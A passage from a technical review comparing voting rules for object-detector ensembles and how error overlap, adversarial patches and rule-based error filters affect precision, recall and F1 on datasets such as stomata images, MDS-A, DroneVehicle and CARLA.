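| Affirmative | 17,003 | 3,600 | 836 | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Consensus | 16,509 | 1,551 | 1,330 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Unanimous | 12,272 | 589 | 5,567 | 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.80 |

Compared with a single run, the consensus rule removed 790 false alarms and lost only 91 stomata. The unanimous rule removed 1,752 false alarms but lost 4,328 stomata.

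A short calculation shows when a stricter rule improves F1. If an ensemble reports D detections, of which T are correct, and there are R real objects, then F1 = 2T/(D + R). A stricter rule discards n of the detections, of which t were correct, and changes F1 to 2(T − t)/(D − n + R). The new value is higher exactly when

t/n < F1/2

where F1 is the score before the change. In other words, discarding a group of detections helps only if the share of correct ones among them is less than half of the current F1.

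For the stomata, moving from the affirmative to the consensus rule discards 2,543 detections, of which 19% were correct. This is below the 44% limit, so F1 rises. Moving on to the unanimous rule discards another 5,199, of which 81% were correct, and F1 falls. Even when F1 is 0.9, keeping a group of detections of which slightly more than half are wrong raises the score. An engineer who considers false alarms worse than misses would set a higher limit.

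A third test used three detectors to find tables in document pages. At an IoU threshold of 0.6, the consensus rule had an F1 of 0.88, the affirmative rule 0.86 and the best single detector 0.85. The unanimous rule had an F1 of only 0.40, partly because the weakest detector, with an F1 of 0.58, could block any detection.

The unanimous rule did best when the ensemble's output was used as training data. Casado-García and Heras labelled 1,620 stomata images by voting on altered copies, then retrained the detector on them. Its mAP rose from 0.80 to 0.88 with unanimous labels, compared with 0.85 for consensus and 0.82 for affirmative labels. But when the altered copies were only flipped and not recoloured, training on unanimous labels reduced F1 from 0.85 to 0.01.

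### Later comparisons

*Ensemble Learning Using YOLO Models for Semiconductor E-Waste Recycling* (2026) applies the same three rules to circuit boards, using six versions of YOLO, a family of fast detectors. The consensus rule did best, reaching an mAP of 59.63% when three of the four strongest detectors had to agree, compared with 54.04% for the best single detector. One possible reason is that components such as capacitors and connectors look alike, so a detection that only one detector reports is more likely to be wrong than in an ordinary photograph. The ensemble was slower, taking 385 milliseconds per image instead of 63. The evidence is fairly weak, because the experimenters had only 620 images, ran each experiment once, and reported the best of many combinations of detectors and rules.

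Voting helps less when one detector is much better than the others. In *Evaluating object detector ensembles for improving the robustness of artifact detection*, Chavarrias-Solano, Garcia-Vega and colleagues (2022) combined two detectors of bubbles, blur and other disturbances in endoscopic video, using a consensus rule that required both to agree. At an IoU threshold of 0.50, the stronger detector had an mAP of 81.95%, the weaker one 51.22% and the ensemble 75.5%. The ensemble was ahead only at the stricter threshold of 0.75, by 60.47% to 59.8%, so the abstract's claim that it is superior to its members holds only for closely fitting boxes.

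*BoardVision*, a system that looks for defects on computer motherboards, also combines a strong detector with a weaker one, but uses their confidence scores instead of requiring agreement. *BoardVision* (2025) reports a precision of 0.964 and a recall of 0.956 for the stronger detector, 0.953 and 0.718 for the weaker one, and 0.967 and 0.962 for the combination. The combination avoided the loss in recall that a consensus rule would probably have caused, but it found only about two more defects than the stronger detector, out of some 360.

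*Lightweight Object Detection Ensemble Framework for Autonomous Vehicles in Challenging Weather Conditions*, an earlier study of road images, also found that one detector was far better than the rest. Merging that detector's outputs for altered copies of an image under the affirmative rule gave the best overall result. Ensembles that included weaker detectors matched this result for bicycles, motorbikes and trucks but did not beat it overall. For buses, the unanimous rule was two percentage points better than the affirmative rule, so the best rule can differ between classes in the same test.

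Raising the quorum can also reduce coverage without improving precision. *VERDICT* (2026) reports a vote among four programs that read chemical structures from images in documents. Each image gets one answer, so there are no boxes to match as there are in object detection. Accepting a structure when two programs agreed gave an answer for 81.7% of images, with a precision of 0.888. Requiring three reduced coverage to 52.1% and raised precision to 0.985. Per 100 images, the stricter rule gave up about 21 correct answers to avoid 8 wrong ones. Requiring all four reduced coverage to 22.4% with no further gain in precision. The experimenters chose the thresholds on the same images they used to report the results, so precision on new images would probably be lower.

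High precision can therefore come from reporting very little. Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, found this problem in detectors for LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. They considered only cars that at least three members of an ensemble had found, then rejected the more uncertain detections until the average share of wrong ones per frame fell below a limit. A frame with no accepted detections counts as having no wrong ones, so an ensemble that reports almost nothing can meet any limit. When they applied thresholds from one condition to another, such as from near to distant cars, those that still met the limit rejected most of the correct detections. For every threshold that meets the limit, they therefore also report the share of correct detections it keeps.

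### Two aerial datasets

Leiva, Ma and colleagues made the most detailed comparison of plurality, quorum and strict votes, which served as baselines for their own method, abductive fusion. They used two datasets with very different ensembles.

The first, MDS-A (Multiple Distribution Shift – Aerial), consists of simulated images of a city from above, with four classes: pedestrian, vehicle, construction and nature. The experimenters trained six detectors, each on one of the weather conditions listed earlier. All six have the same architecture and started from the same pretrained network. The experimenters then tested them on 15 sets of images with mixed weather, which none of the detectors had seen in training. These sets range from scenes with one dominant condition to AM_1, in which all the conditions are equally intense.

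The second dataset, DroneVehicle, contains real aerial photographs of traffic, each paired with an infrared image of the same scene. One detector learned from 2,000 colour images and the other from the 2,000 matching infrared images. The test set has 250 colour and 250 infrared images from different places, and both detectors process all 500. Both detectors learned to recognize cars, trucks and buses, but not the dataset's other two vehicle classes, vans and freight cars.

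Before any vote, the experimenters used the ground truth (the objects marked in the test images) to decide which boxes belonged to the same object. A box belongs to a marked object if their IoU is at least 0.5. If one detector has several such boxes for an object, only the best-fitting one counts, whatever its label.

A system in use has no marked objects and must compare the boxes with each other, which is harder. Suppose two detectors draw boxes of the correct size for a vehicle 100 pixels wide, but one places its box 33 pixels too far left and the other 33 pixels too far right. Each box has an IoU of about 0.5 with the vehicle, so ground-truth matching assigns both to it. But their IoU with each other is only 34/166, or 0.20, and a system that requires 0.5 to group boxes would treat them as two objects. The test therefore measures how well the rules choose labels when the grouping is already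 correct.

According to the main text, the experimenters also removed every detection on MDS-A that matched no marked object. The supplement states that unmatched detections were kept, which contradicts this but fits the DroneVehicle results, where they count as false positives. If the main text is right, the only errors left on MDS-A were misses and wrong labels. In the example with the horse and the shadow, the shadow would be deleted before the vote.

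### Plurality wins on MDS-A

The table gives F1 averaged over the 15 test sets, and separately for MDS-A_1 and the hardest set, AM_1.

| Method | Average of 15 sets | MDS-A_1 | AM_1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average single detector | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.21 |
| Best single detector | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Plurality vote | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.34 |
| Plurality without tie-break | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.34 |
| Quorum vote | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.19 |
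| Strict vote | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.19 |

The plurality vote beat the best single detector on all 15 test sets, by 0.04 to 0.11. This is useful in an unfamiliar environment, where there are no labelled images to show which detector is best. The quorum and strict votes scored below the average single detector on every test set, so picking one detector at random would have been slightly better than requiring four of the six to detect each object. These two votes gave almost identical results, as expected with six detectors, and the confidence tie-break made little difference.

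The quorum vote returns either the same label as the plurality vote or nothing, so its lower score must come from the detections it discards. On MDS-A_1, the plurality vote scored 0.76 and the quorum vote 0.59, which is possible only if more than half of the discarded detections had the right label. Most were of objects that one, two or three detectors had labelled correctly and the others had missed.

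Three features of the experiment favour the plurality vote. Each detector had learned only one kind of weather, so a missing box was weak evidence that no object was there. The detectors also returned a box only if its confidence score was at least 0.7, which tends to increase misses and reduce false alarms. Removing the unmatched detections eliminated the main disadvantage of accepting an object that only one detector reports.

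The plurality vote's lead of 0.17 might disappear if the removed detections were counted. On MDS-A_1, about one additional false positive for every two real objects would lower its score to 0.59, assuming that the quorum vote rejected all of them. On DroneVehicle, each detector produced about nine false positives per 100 real objects. At that rate, six detectors would produce about 54 per 100 if none of their errors coincided, which would be enough to erase the lead. The real number on MDS-A may be much lower, since the scenes and detectors are different.

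Leiva, Ma and colleagues calculated the score of an ideal rule that picks the right label whenever at least one detector has reported it. Even this rule would leave many errors. The plurality vote scored close to it, while the quorum and strict votes scored far below. Most of the plurality vote's remaining errors therefore involve objects that no detector both found and labelled correctly, which no combining rule can recover.

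### DroneVehicle: where the gains and losses come from

The DroneVehicle results include the unmatched detections and give precision and recall for each rule.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour detector | 0.841 | 0.514 | 0.638 |
| Infrared detector | 0.871 | 0.558 | 0.680 |
| Plurality vote | 0.785 | 0.588 | 0.672 |
| Quorum vote | 0.962 | 0.484 | 0.644 |
| Strict vote | 0.962 | 0.484 | 0.644 |

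With two detectors, the quorum vote accepts an object only if both find it, and the plurality vote accepts everything that either finds. The detectors almost never disagreed about the class of an object, so the table can be broken down into what both detectors reported and what only one reported. For every 1,000 real objects:

| Reported by | Correct | Wrong | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both detectors | 484 | 19 | 96% |
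| Infrared detector only | 74 | 64 | 54% |
| Colour detector only | 30 | 78 | 28% |

The F1 rule from the stomata example explains the ranking. The quorum vote has an F1 of 0.644, so adding a group of detections raises F1 if more than 32% of them are correct. The infrared detector's additional detections are well above this limit and raise F1 to 0.680. The limit is then 34%, but only 28% of the colour detector's additional detections are correct, so adding them, which gives the plurality vote, lowers F1 to 0.672. By this measure, the best policy was to ignore the colour detector altogether, although the plurality vote would be better for someone who wanted to miss as few vehicles as possible.

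Leiva, Ma and colleagues report that on DroneVehicle the quorum vote had 9.1 percentage points more precision than the infrared detector and 7.4 points less recall. Its F1 score was 0.028 lower than the plurality vote's, whereas on MDS-A it was 0.18 lower on average. These results do not support the paper's claim that the quorum vote lost recall on DroneVehicle without a proportional gain in precision, while on MDS-A it benefits from six independent votes.

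Their abstract also repeats the common claim that majority voting raises precision but lowers recall. On DroneVehicle, this was true of the quorum and strict votes but not of the plurality vote, which had 3.0 points more recall and 8.6 points less precision than the infrared detector.

### A majority vote that scored 0.28

The difference between rules also makes papers harder to compare. In an earlier study, Leiva, Ngu and colleagues tested a "majority vote" on MDS-A_1 and reported an F1 of 0.28, far below the best single detector (0.57) and the average detector (0.52). In the later study, the plurality vote scored 0.76 on the same test set, but several things besides the rule had changed.

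The earlier six detectors used an older architecture, and the best of them scored 0.57 on MDS-A_1, compared with 0.70 for the best of the later six. Better detectors account for some of the improvement, but the majority vote also improved relative to the best detector in each set, from half its score to above it.

The earlier study also matched boxes to objects much more strictly, requiring an IoU above 0.9. The experimenters assigned an object the remaining box with the highest IoU only when no detector passed this threshold. Many objects would therefore have had a box from only one or two of the six detectors, even if the others had found them too. A quorum vote rejects such objects, although a plurality vote keeps them. The later study lowered the threshold to 0.5 and removed unmatched detections, a step that the earlier paper does not describe.

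The earlier paper does not specify how its vote counts a missing detection. That vote scored below the average single detector on all 15 test sets. The quorum and strict votes in the later study also scored below the average single detector, which suggests that the earlier vote counted missing detections against an object.

The majority vote's F1 of 0.28 may be unreliable. In the earlier paper, the accuracy and F1 for the best detector and for abductive fusion fit the formula accuracy = F1/(2 − F1). By that formula, an F1 of 0.28 should give the majority vote an accuracy of 0.16, but the paper reports 0.34, which would correspond to an F1 of 0.51. Either the experimenters calculated one of the two scores differently for this method, or one of the scores is wrong. If 0.51 is the comparable figure, the majority vote did about as well as the average detector on this test set.

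The later study compares the rules more cleanly because it uses the same detectors, images and matching for each. In that study, changing only the voting rule from plurality to quorum lowered F1 on MDS-A_1 from 0.76 to 0.59. The baseline also affects how good a new method looks. Abductive fusion scored more than twice as high as the majority vote on MDS-A_1 in the earlier paper, but no better than the plurality vote on unattacked images in the later one.

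## Measurements of how often detectors fail on the same object

Most of the plurality vote's remaining errors on MDS-A involved objects that none of the six detectors had both found and labelled correctly. The number of such objects depends on how often the detectors fail on the same object, which anyone with a labelled test set can measure.

### Coverage and certainty

Nagao and Machida measure this overlap without choosing a combining rule. For each image, they list every marked object and every false alarm that any detector raised. Coverage is the share of this list that at least one detector got right, and certainty is the share that all of them got right. (A detector gets another detector's false alarm right by not raising it.) If O is the list and E₁ to E_N are the items on which each of the N detectors erred, then

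coverage = 1 − |E₁ ∩ … ∩ E_N| / |O|

certainty = 1 − |E₁ ∪ … ∪ E_N| / |O|

The final figures are averages over all test images.

In one example, two detectors process a picture of a person, a bike and a dog. Both find the person, one finds the bike and neither finds the dog, so coverage is 2/3 and certainty is 1/3. Earlier versions of the two measures, designed for image classifiers, count whole images instead of objects. Both would be 0 here because neither detector found all three objects.

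Nagao and Machida present certainty and coverage as lower and upper bounds on the reliability of any voting rule. No vote discards a correct detection that all detectors share, and no vote can correct an error they all share. But even a good rule may not come close to the upper bound. If two detectors miss objects but never raise false alarms, the affirmative rule reaches the upper bound and the unanimous rule the lower one. If they find every object but each raises its own false alarms, the reverse is true. Real detectors make both kinds of error, and certainty and coverage don't show in what proportion.

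Coverage also rises when one detector raises false alarms that the other does not. Suppose two identical detectors find the same six of ten objects, so that coverage is 0.6. If one of them starts raising ten false alarms, the list grows to 20 items, but the only errors the detectors share are still the four objects they both miss, so coverage rises to 0.8. Certainty falls from 0.6 to 0.3, which is a reason to read the two numbers together.

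### Pairs and triples in a driving simulator

Nagao and Machida tested seven detectors on 2,000 images from CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, in all 21 pairs and all 35 triples. The table shows mAP under each combining rule for a selection of these. For pairs, the paper's consensus rule is the same as the affirmative rule.

| Detectors | Coverage | Certainty | Affirmative | Consensus | Unanimous |
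|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS, SSD | 0.929 | 0.678 | 0.551 | – | 0.445 |
| RT-DETR, RetinaNet | 0.918 | 0.731 | 0.591 | – | 0.529 |
| YOLOv8n, YOLOv11n | 0.855 | 0.768 | 0.509 | – | 0.472 |
| SSD, YOLOv5n | 0.842 | 0.702 | 0.473 | – | 0.396 |
| RT-DETR, FCOS, SSD | 0.947 | 0.641 | 0.556 | 0.557 | 0.412 |
| YOLOv8n, RetinaNet, FCOS | 0.939 | 0.707 | 0.593 | 0.571 | 0.493 |
| YOLOv8n, RetinaNet, YOLOv11n | 0.914 | 0.737 | 0.585 | 0.520 | 0.485 |
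| YOLOv8n, YOLOv5n, YOLOv11n | 0.869 | 0.733 | 0.487 | 0.494 | 0.431 |

High coverage did not guarantee a good ensemble. FCOS and SSD had the highest coverage of any pair, but their best mAP as an ensemble was 0.551, below the 0.570 that FCOS scored alone. The best triple reached 0.593, only slightly above RetinaNet alone at 0.588.

Nagao and Machida recommend the affirmative or consensus rule when coverage is high or the gap between coverage and certainty is wide, and the unanimous rule when certainty is high. They base this on correlations across the 35 triples. Coverage correlated with mAP at 0.72 under the affirmative rule and 0.61 under the consensus rule, while certainty correlated with mAP at 0.47 under the unanimous rule and close to zero under the other two.

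The correlation does not support the half of the guideline about the unanimous rule. It shows that the unanimous rule does better on triples with high certainty than on other triples, but the designer wants to know which rule is best for a given triple. The affirmative rule beat the unanimous rule in all 56 ensembles, including the triple with the highest certainty (YOLOv8n, RetinaNet and YOLOv11n), where it scored 0.585 against 0.485. The affirmative rule was best in 31 triples and the consensus rule was best in the other four, which included the three triples with the lowest coverage. As on Pascal VOC, the choice of mAP may have favoured the affirmative rule.

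They also advise designers adding a third detector to choose the one with the lowest certainty with each of the existing two. RT-DETR fits this advice, since adding it to FCOS and SSD gave the highest coverage of any triple. But YOLOv5n has lower certainty with both FCOS and SSD than YOLOv11n does, yet adding it gave slightly less coverage (0.937 against 0.941). With only seven candidates, measuring every triple is simpler.

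### Agreement beyond what accuracy predicts

Two accurate detectors will usually be right about the same objects even if their errors are independent, so raw agreement says little about shared error. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Cohen's kappa compares how often two detectors agree with how often independent detectors of the same accuracy would agree. Two detectors agree on an item if both are right or both are wrong. Kappa is 0 if their errors are independent and 1 if they always fail on the same items. In *Beyond accuracy*, Geirhos and colleagues (2020) applied kappa to image classifiers under the name "error consistency". They found that convolutional networks made very similar errors to one another, whereas agreement between networks and people was little above chance.

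Kappa can be estimated for the CARLA pairs from coverage and certainty, assuming the two detectors in each pair are equally accurate. If their accuracies differ, the true values are slightly higher. YOLOv8n and YOLOv11n were both right on 76.8% of items and both wrong on 14.5%, so they agreed on 91.4%. Independent detectors of the same accuracy would agree on 69.4% and both be wrong on 3.6%. This gives a kappa of 0.72, the highest of the 21 pairs. The lowest, 0.20 for FCOS and SSD, is still above zero, so every pair failed together more often than independent detectors would.

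Pairs of detectors with different architectures often had lower agreement, but not always. The three pairs within the YOLO family had kappas of 0.68 to 0.72, while RT-DETR and FCOS, which work quite differently, had a kappa of 0.32. But SSD also differs in design from the YOLO detectors, and its kappas with them were still 0.57 to 0.64. SSD and YOLOv5n had the lowest coverage of any pair, lower even than the pairs within the YOLO family. RetinaNet and FCOS use the same type of network to extract features, yet their kappa was only 0.42. An engineer who picks detectors by architecture name could therefore end up with a much less diverse ensemble than expected.

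*Exploring Model Learning Heterogeneity for Boosting Ensemble Robustness* (Wu, Chow and colleagues, 2023) found a clearer benefit from mixing architectures on everyday photographs. EfficientDet-B7 alone had an mAP of 50.8%. Adding its close relative EfficientDet-B6 raised this to 51.4%, while adding DetectoRS, a different design, raised it to 53.4%, although DetectoRS alone was slightly less accurate than EfficientDet-B7. All six of the paper's detectors together scored 53.2%, no better than the pair of EfficientDet-B7 and DetectoRS.

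Liu, Wei and colleagues (2019) tested such measures on image classifiers in *Deep Neural Network Ensembles against Deception*. A high kappa helped them rule out bad ensembles, but a low one didn't identify the most accurate ensemble. Two poor detectors can have a low kappa simply because they make different mistakes.

Giving one detector several views of the same scene adds diversity with fewer resources than using several detectors. Nagao and Machida ran YOLOv8n on images from five cameras, placed at most 60 centimetres to either side of the centre. Coverage rose from 0.806 with one camera to 0.903 with five, compared with 0.956 for five different detectors on one camera. But mAP fell under every rule, from 0.522 with one camera to between 0.308 and 0.387 with five, at least partly because objects were displaced or hidden in the outer cameras' images.

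### Detectors that agree and are often wrong

Leiva, Ma and colleagues put the inconsistency between the two DroneVehicle detectors at about 0.0002, or roughly two conflicts for every 10,000 labels. The plurality vote still had an F1 of only 0.672. Both results are possible because a conflict can arise only where both detectors report something, so a truck that both miss does not count as one.

In the counts derived earlier from precision and recall, both detectors got 484 of every 1,000 real objects right, exactly one got 104 right, and neither got the other 412 right. If their errors had been independent, both would have failed on only about 215 objects. Kappa for the real objects is 0.79. Including false alarms, as Nagao and Machida do, lowers it to about 0.58, which is still closer to the values for the YOLO pairs than to the value for FCOS and SSD.

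This value is surprisingly high, since detectors trained on colour and infrared images might be expected to have different weaknesses. This may be partly because the training images showed the same scenes and, at test time, both detectors processed the same image, whichever camera it came from. The experiment therefore measures the effect of different training data, not of two sensors observing one scene together. Some of the shared misses may also be vans and freight cars, which neither detector had learned to recognize.

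### Why one altered image can fool several detectors

To alter an image, an attacker usually starts from a detector's gradient, which shows how to change each pixel to increase the detector's error the most. If two detectors have similar gradients, a change that harms one will also harm the other. Liu and colleagues cite research in which altered images fooled other models trained on the same dataset, and even models trained on separate parts of it. They add that attacks transfer less well when the attacker wants a particular wrong label, and that different models rarely assign an altered image to the same wrong class, both of which favour a plurality vote.

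Wu, Chow and colleagues relate an ensemble's vulnerability to the correlation between its members' gradients. If the gradients average zero, have the same spread σ and have the same correlation ρ for every pair, the damage that a very small change can do to the average of N detectors is proportional to

σ × √((1 + (N − 1)ρ) / N)

The quantity under the square root is 1 divided by the effective number of voters, with ρ now measuring the similarity of gradients instead of errors. At ρ = 0.3, an ensemble of six is 65% as vulnerable as one detector, and adding more members cannot reduce this below 55%. The formula describes the average loss, not whether the winning label changes. It applies only to very small changes to the input, so it does not cover a printed patch, which completely alters part of the scene.

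### Measured transfer between detectors

Wu, Chow and colleagues altered 500 Pascal VOC images to fool one detector and then gave them to an ensemble of that detector and two others. No pixel changed by more than 8 of 255 brightness levels. One attack made the detector miss objects and the other made it mislabel them. The ensemble merged boxes under a rule that required two of the three detectors to agree. The table gives mAP as a percentage.

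| Detector attacked | Attack | That detector | Ensemble of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 86.0 |
| SSD | vanishing | 31.2 | 67.6 |
| SSD | mislabelling | 1.2 | 65.9 |
| YOLOv3 | vanishing | 1.2 | 75.9 |
| YOLOv3 | mislabelling | 3.2 | 76.2 |
| Faster R-CNN | vanishing | 0.1 | 81.2 |
| Faster R-CNN | mislabelling | 2.1 | 82.3 |

The ensemble's accuracy fell by 4 to 20 percentage points, while each attacked detector became much less accurate or nearly useless. Some of the ensemble's loss came from missing votes rather than from attacks transferring between detectors. If SSD and one other detector normally find a chair, disabling SSD leaves the chair with one vote, and the ensemble drops it even if the attack had no effect on the other detectors. In some images, the attack did transfer. In one, an attack on SSD made it label a person as a train and made Faster R-CNN report a person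 and a bicycle that were not there, but YOLOv3 was unaffected. In another, SSD stopped detecting three people, and YOLOv3 stopped detecting one of the three.

An ensemble of only SSD and YOLOv3 fell from 84.2% to 40.0% when the attack made SSD mislabel objects. Wu, Chow and colleagues attribute this to the pair's lower diversity, but a more obvious cause is their voting rule, which keeps a group of boxes if at least half of the detectors support it. With two detectors, one is enough, so every false label from SSD entered the output even without support from YOLOv3.

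Adding a model trained for a different task helped the ensemble more than adding another detector. The fourth member was either another detector or a segmentation model, which assigns a class to each pixel. The segmentation model's output was converted into boxes. Under the mislabelling attack on SSD, the extra detector raised the ensemble's mAP from 65.9% to 68.4%, and the segmentation model raised it to 71.8%, although it was the less accurate of the two on its own.

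A second type of sensor should be even harder to fool with the same change, because a pattern printed on a car alters its colours but barely alters its shape, which LiDAR measures. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2020) found in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Sensor Fusion Models* that networks combining a camera with LiDAR were usually more robust to an attack on one source than networks with a single sensor. *Sensor Adversarial Traits* (2021) reports that the second input gave only limited protection in the one fusion model it studied. *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries* reports that standard fusion methods failed even when the unattacked inputs were sufficient for a correct answer.

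These findings are compatible, because a fusion network can be safer than a camera alone and still be easy to attack. They concern networks that mix the sensors' features internally, so a corrupted input can affect all later processing. The experiments did not test ensembles that vote on the final outputs of separate detectors, where each sensor affects only its own vote.

### Ensembles built as a defence

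Liu and her co-workers used these observations to develop a series of defences. Wei and Liu (2020), in *Robust Deep Learning Ensemble against Deception*, selected image classifiers that respond very differently to difficult inputs, reasoning that an attack transfers poorly between models with conflicting gradients. Chow and Liu (2021) extended the approach to object detection with FUSE, a system that reconciles the detectors' outputs in three steps, deciding whether there is an object, where its box should be and which class it belongs to. They tested eleven detectors from three families on two datasets, and claim strong robustness to attacks, including printed patches.

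These results depend on what the attacker knows. Wu, Chow and colleagues assume an attacker with access to only one member of the ensemble. Wei and Liu evaluated eleven kinds of attack, all aimed at the single classifier they wanted to protect. An attacker who knows the other members can search for one change that fools every member at once, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that such attacks have caused earlier defences to fail badly.

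Pang and colleagues (2019) trained the members of a classifier ensemble to differ from one another in their scores for the wrong classes, in an attempt to reduce the transfer of attacks between them. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented this defence and twelve other published defences with attacks designed for each one. Diversity had made the ensemble harder to fool with standard attacks, but some changes to the input could still fool it.

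### AdROD: new detectors for every frame

One response is to keep changing the ensemble so that the attacker can't know its members. *AdROD* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) starts from one trained detector, a small version of YOLO. A second network, called a hypernetwork, turns random numbers into small adjustments to the detector's weights, so the system can generate ten new detectors for every video frame. It combines their outputs under the affirmative rule or a refined version of it.

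Wu, Guo and colleagues compare two kinds of diversity. Weight diversity comes from a training penalty for similar weights among the generated detectors. For functional diversity, the system also shuffles the pixels within small blocks of the image, in a different order for each detector, and trains each detector on its own shuffled version. A patch designed for the original image is therefore scrambled differently for each detector.

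In one study, researchers digitally added adversarial patches to images of stop signs and counted an attack as successful if the sign went undetected, received the wrong label or had a badly placed box. They measured mAP separately on unattacked images of many classes.

| Defence | Attack success | mAP without attack |
|---|---|---|
| Original detector, undefended | 72.8% | 0.562 |
| Ten detectors, no added diversity | 70.5% | 0.562 |
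| Weight diversity | 61.3% | 0.544 |
| Functional diversity | 49.8% | 0.476 |
| Both | 19.5% | 0.424 |
| Both, with selective merging | 19.5% | 0.541 |

Running ten detectors was almost useless without diversity. If the patch fooled each detector in 72.8% of images and their failures were independent, all ten would fail together in 4% of images. The measured rate was 70.5%, so the generated detectors behaved nearly like copies of one another, and weight diversity alone changed this only a little. Combining the two kinds of diversity lowered the patch's success rate far below 43%, the rate expected if each kind had reduced it by the same proportion as it did alone.

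Combining the ten detectors under the affirmative rule lowered mAP from 0.562 to 0.424, because the rule keeps every detector's false alarms and shuffling makes the detectors miss more objects. Selective merging recovers most of this loss. It keeps confident detections and adds less confident ones only where the detectors disagree most about whether an object is present. An attacked sign tends to cause such disagreement because the patch hides it from some detectors but not others, while ordinary false alarms are more consistent across detectors. The system then adds the original detector's output on the unshuffled image.

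With selective merging, AdROD also reduced the success of patches on people, traffic lights and cars, for example from 91.3% to 24.7% for one patch on cars. In recordings from an independently organized vehicle test, it reduced the success of two stop-sign patches from 75.9% to 31.0% and from 71.9% to 21.9%. However, the extra detectors lowered the frame rate from 66.9 to 5.4 frames per second on the car computer that Wu, Guo and colleagues used. A faster mode runs the ensemble only after a tracked object suddenly disappears, and averaged 13.9 frames per second under attack.

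They also tested attackers who knew the whole design except the random numbers in use. When such an attacker designed a patch against the original detector and two generated ones, its success rate against AdROD rose from 19.5% to at most 25.7%. With ten generated detectors, the rate fell to between 15.3% and 18.4%, and even against the original detector the patch succeeded in only 22.2% to 32.6% of images. A single patch that fools many different detectors is evidently hard to find, at least with the search methods they tried. Outside researchers have not yet given AdROD the kind of re-evaluation that Pang's ensemble failed.

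### Hiding objects and inventing them

AdROD uses the affirmative rule because its attackers try to hide real objects. Under this rule, a patch has to fool every detector to hide an object, while under the unanimous rule it has to fool only one. An attacker who wants the ensemble to report a pedestrian who isn't there has to fool only one detector under the affirmative rule, but all of them under the unanimous rule.

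Suppose an attack has a 30% chance of fooling each of three detectors independently. Its chance of success then depends on the voting rule as follows.

| Rule | Real object hidden | Invented object accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Affirmative | 2.7% | 65.7% |
| Consensus | 21.6% | 21.6% |
| Unanimous | 65.7% | 2.7% |

The two columns mirror each other, so a rule that is strong against one attack is equally weak against the other. If the detectors always fail together, every entry in the table becomes 30% and the choice of rule makes no difference. Transfer between detectors therefore makes the best rule for each attack less effective, but it also reduces the harm from choosing the wrong rule.

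Wu, Guo and colleagues state that AdROD does not address invented objects, such as phantom road signs. Some of these might deceive people too, and a convincing projected sign would cause the same error with every camera. Generating more varied detectors would help little, and the researchers suggest instead checking whether the object exists or fits its surroundings.

Mislabelling combines both attacks, since the attacker has to remove the right label and insert a wrong one. If the attack fools only some of the detectors, the affirmative rule returns both labels and the unanimous rule returns neither. To recover only the right label, a system has to choose between the conflicting detections using something other than the number of detectors that support each.

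## How consistency-based fusion decides which detections to accept

Two groups around Leiva developed abductive fusion, which chooses between conflicting detections without counting votes. It discards detections that look like mistakes, then accepts as many of the remaining labels as it can while keeping contradictions under a limit. If an object still has several labels, a tie-break chooses between them. Abduction means reasoning from observations to an explanation for them. The method builds on the logic-based diagnosis of the 1980s, in which Reiter, Poole and others looked for assumptions about a machine's working and faulty parts that were consistent with its behaviour. In abductive fusion, a "part" is one detector's output for one class, such as everything that detector 2 labels "truck".

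### Rules that flag a detector's errors

The filter originated in work on movement data. Xi, Scaria and colleagues (2023), in *Rule-Based Error Detection and Correction to Operationalize Movement Trajectory Classification*, studied classifiers that infer from a GPS trace whether someone was walking, cycling, driving, or travelling by bus or train. Such a classifier always mislabels a kind of movement that was missing from its training data, such as a rented scooter. They therefore learned error-detection rules of the form

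error(ω) ← pred_c(ω) ∧ (cond₁(ω) ∨ cond₂(ω) ∨ …)

If the model assigns class c to sample ω and at least one of the listed conditions holds, the system treats the prediction as an error and discards it.

*Multiple Distribution Shift* (Ngu, Taparia and colleagues, 2025), which introduced MDS-A, used conditions written by people for aerial images. One checks whether the colours inside a box are green, and another checks whether a pedestrian's box overlaps a vehicle's.

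The effect of such a rule depends on two quantities. Its support s is the share of the detector's outputs for the class that it flags, and its confidence q is the share of flagged outputs that are really wrong. If the detector has precision P and recall R before filtering, then

change in precision = s/(1 − s) × (q − (1 − P))

loss of recall = (1 − q) × s × R/P

Xi and colleagues proved the recall formula. *Probabilistic Foundations for Metacognition via Hybrid-AI* (Shakarian, Simari and Bastian, 2025) derives both formulas without assuming that any of the events are independent. Precision rises exactly when q is greater than 1 − P, that is, when flagged detections are wrong more often than the detector's outputs for that class in general. Recall cannot rise, because the filter adds no detections.

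Improving F1 is harder than improving precision. By the rule derived earlier for the stomata, discarding detections raises F1 only if the fraction of them that are correct is below F1/2, so q must exceed 1 − F1/2. On the first test set used by Ngu and colleagues, the rules for the detector trained on clear images raised its precision from 0.35 to 0.62, lowered its recall from 0.27 to 0.25, and raised its F1 from 0.31 to 0.36. The precision and recall figures imply that the rules flagged about 48 of every 100 detections, of which about 45 were wrong. For the detector trained on snow, only a little over half of the flagged detections were wrong. That exceeded the 41% needed to improve precision, which rose from 0.59 to 0.61, but not the roughly 72% needed to improve F1, which fell from 0.57 to 0.55. The rules had no measurable effect on the detectors trained on rain, fog and maple leaves.

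An algorithm builds each rule from a list of candidate conditions. It repeatedly adds the condition that catches the most errors, as long as the rule does not discard too many correct detections. The strictness ε sets this limit as a share of the real objects of the class in the training data. With 1,000 trucks and ε = 0.1, for example, the rule may discard at most 100 correct truck detections. The limit is not guaranteed to hold in new environments, although it did in the tests by Ngu and colleagues. They set ε to 0.5, which allowed recall to fall by 50 percentage points, but it fell by at most 5.

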